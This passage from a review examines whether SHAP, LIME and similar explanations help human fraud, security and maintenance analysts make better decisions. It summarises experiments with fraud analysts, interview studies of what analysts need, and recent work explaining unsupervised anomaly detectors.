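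The simulation shows that past cases contain useful information, but it doesn't test whether people would use it well, because the simulated user weighs every case exactly as the formula prescribes. On the fraud data, the method typically needed at least 20 past cases to outperform the model's confidence, and a busy analyst might look at only the nearest few.

In a separate usability test, four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried a dashboard that showed the past cases, the SHAP values and the confidence score. They gave its usefulness an average rating of 5.64 out of 7. The rating was for the whole dashboard, not just the past cases, and the test did not measure whether the analysts made better decisions.

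### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on real fraud alerts. An online retailer used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to score each order for risk. Three professional analysts reviewed orders for which the model was uncertain. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data and the score, and finally both of these with the six most important features according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

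Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts escalate difficult orders to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

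Their main measure was "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, including long-term harm, while rejecting a genuine order costs 80% of its value. The 2022 times in the table include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order.

| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds per order | 2022 accuracy | 2022 regret | 2022 seconds per order |
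|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
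| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2021, the score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made analysts more accurate, but adding explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The evidence on explanations changed less than this contrast suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The effect of the score reversed more clearly.

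The fraud rate accounts for some of the difference. The analysts approved most orders, which leads to fewer errors when 15% are fraudulent than when half are. If they had made errors at the same rates in 2021 with only 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so data alone would no longer have given the highest accuracy. The score would still have appeared to lower accuracy, but this may be chance, with only about 200 orders per condition.

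The results also depend on the measure used. With 15% fraud, approving every order would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any 2022 condition. But if fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, approving every order would give a regret of about 13%, worse than in any condition. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the worst regret, so researchers who measured only accuracy could have recommended it.

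In 2022, the score saved time mostly by reducing escalations, from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%. Excluding the ten-minute penalty, analysts spent about 38 seconds per order with the score, 42 to 49 with real explanations and 49 to 53 with fake ones. The explanations seem to have mostly given analysts more to read.

Analysts also said they were sure of their decision on more orders with real explanations (27% to 36%) than with the score alone (24%), but they did not make better decisions or escalate significantly fewer orders. Their confidence fell again with the fake explanations, so they could apparently tell good explanations from bad ones, but this did not change what they did.

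The 2022 experiment had only three analysts, although they were all the fraud analysts the company had. It found no significant effect of explanations on regret, which doesn't prove that there is none. Still, it is the most realistic of these tests, and none of the three explanation methods did better than the score alone.

### Why a ranked list can leave the decision unchanged

An attribution identifies what raised the score, but the analyst has to decide whether the event matters and what to do about it. Suppose an order of value v has probability p of being fraudulent. Under the costs from the 2022 experiment, approving it costs 3pv on average and rejecting it costs 0.8(1 − p)v. Ignoring escalation, the analyst should reject the order if p is above 0.8/3.8, or about 21%. An explanation improves the decision only if it moves the analyst's estimate of p from the wrong side of 21% to the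 right side.

A ranked list of features often can't help an analyst decide whether an order is fraudulent, because it divides a score the analyst has already seen among features the analyst can also see. It adds information about the model but not about the customer. For example, the list might show that an order is large and going to a new address, which could mean a stolen card or a birthday present. Calling the customer would help the analyst find out which it is more than a more faithful attribution would.

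A list of feature attributions can still help if it points to something the analyst would have missed, or shows that the model relied on a feature that should not matter. But experienced analysts may already know what to look for, and the lists can be repetitive. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, one of the model's 111 features appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations.

Feature attributions help analysts less with one-class detectors than with supervised models. A supervised fraud model's attributions point to features that helped separate past frauds from genuine orders, whereas a one-class detector's point to whatever is unusual, such as a customer's first payment to a hospital. For the two-sensor reading of (0, 2), the Shapley values would be the same whether sensor 1 had failed or a technician had disconnected it for maintenance.

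A list of feature attributions may also be at the wrong level of detail for analysts. Nekka and colleagues, who explain unusual links in networks, argue that an analyst wants to know whether an alert came from a suspicious counterparty or from a suspicious pattern of past interactions, and that a single list of links can't show which. *CyberShapley*, a method for explaining computer-security anomalies, was motivated by the related complaint that analysts have to do further work to understand explanations made of low-level features.

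### What analysts say they need

In *PIXAL*, Montambault, Brumar and colleagues (2022) interviewed six analysts whose jobs involve detecting anomalies, five at a car insurer and one in health care. The analysts described three tasks that their tools support poorly.

The analysts need to group related anomalies, because it is easier to infer a cause from a pattern than from a single record. They also need to check the results against their knowledge of the business, since a record can be statistically odd for an ordinary reason. None of them would report a detector's output without inspecting it first. They also need an account they can give managers, who can't act on a list of odd records or statistics.

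The researchers built a tool around these needs. It searches for simple rules that describe groups of records with high anomaly scores. The scores can come from any anomaly detector, so the tool could also work with Deep SVDD. A rule might cover sales in Boston between November and January on days with heavy precipitation. Analysts can edit the rules, compare the groups with other data and look for features that vary with the anomaly score. In the Boston example, they might conclude that winter storms had reduced sales.

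Three analysts watched a demonstration of the tool, guided the exploration with their questions, and said it would help them. The researchers did not test whether the tool led analysts to correct conclusions. An earlier version let analysts steer the search for rules, and some steered it towards causes they already suspected, so a tool that fits analysts' reasoning can also reinforce their mistakes.

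The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed wanted to check explanations against other data and their team's past decisions, and to know how accurate earlier explanations had been. One analyst double-checked the explanations carefully, and another stopped using any that did not make sense.

Security analysts, who look for attacks on an organisation's computers, also want context. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted short summaries, evidence such as where an email came from, and recommended next steps. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions while handling live alerts, although specialists who investigate attacks in depth may need more detail. Participants were also willing to accept explanations from less accurate models if the explanations seemed relevant and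 well supported. Their preferences are therefore a guide to which explanations analysts will use, but don't establish whether those explanations will improve their decisions.

### Few tests with unsupervised detectors

Experiments that measure analysts' decisions with an unsupervised detector are hard to find, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) measured decisions, but its explanations came from supervised classifiers. The assistant suggests which information to look at for each security alert and shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack. With its help, 13 non-experts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster. This is encouraging for tools that select relevant context, but it doesn't show how much SHAP contributed. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a 40-person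 experiment on how confidence signals affect security analysts but leaves it to future work.

The term "anomaly detection" can also be misleading here. *NLLog* (2026) uses it for a system that gives security analysts a ranked list of up to 15 log sentences, but the underlying model is a supervised classifier.

Other recent work does explain unsupervised detectors. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies SHAP to an isolation forest that flags unusual access to health records. In one type of flagged session, staff open the record of another provider's patient at an odd hour. The paper argues that such details help reviewers tell suspicious access from harmless access. This is plausible, but it needs a test like the one with the fraud analysts.

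For maintenance, *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) explains the alerts of an autoencoder with a method called ARCANA. For a flagged reading x, it searches for a corrected reading x′ that minimises

(1 − α) · ½‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² + α‖x′ − x‖₁

where AE(x′) is the autoencoder's reconstruction and α is 0.8. The first term favours a reading that the autoencoder reconstructs well, and the second favours changing few measurements. The method then averages the sizes of the corrections over the whole period of the anomaly, so a technician gets one list per event instead of one per reading. This meets part of the need for grouping, though the technician still has to work out which fault would produce those deviations.

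*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) uses attributions to compare alerts with known cases. An autoencoder flagged 41 of 209 trading days, including all 10 on which regulators had identified manipulation. The researchers compute SHAP values for each flagged day and use them to check whether the highest-scoring of the other 31 flagged days resemble the 10 known cases or ordinary market volatility. This comparison can help an investigator decide which days to examine first. But a resemblance can't confirm manipulation, because honest trading could produce the same unusual prices and volumes.
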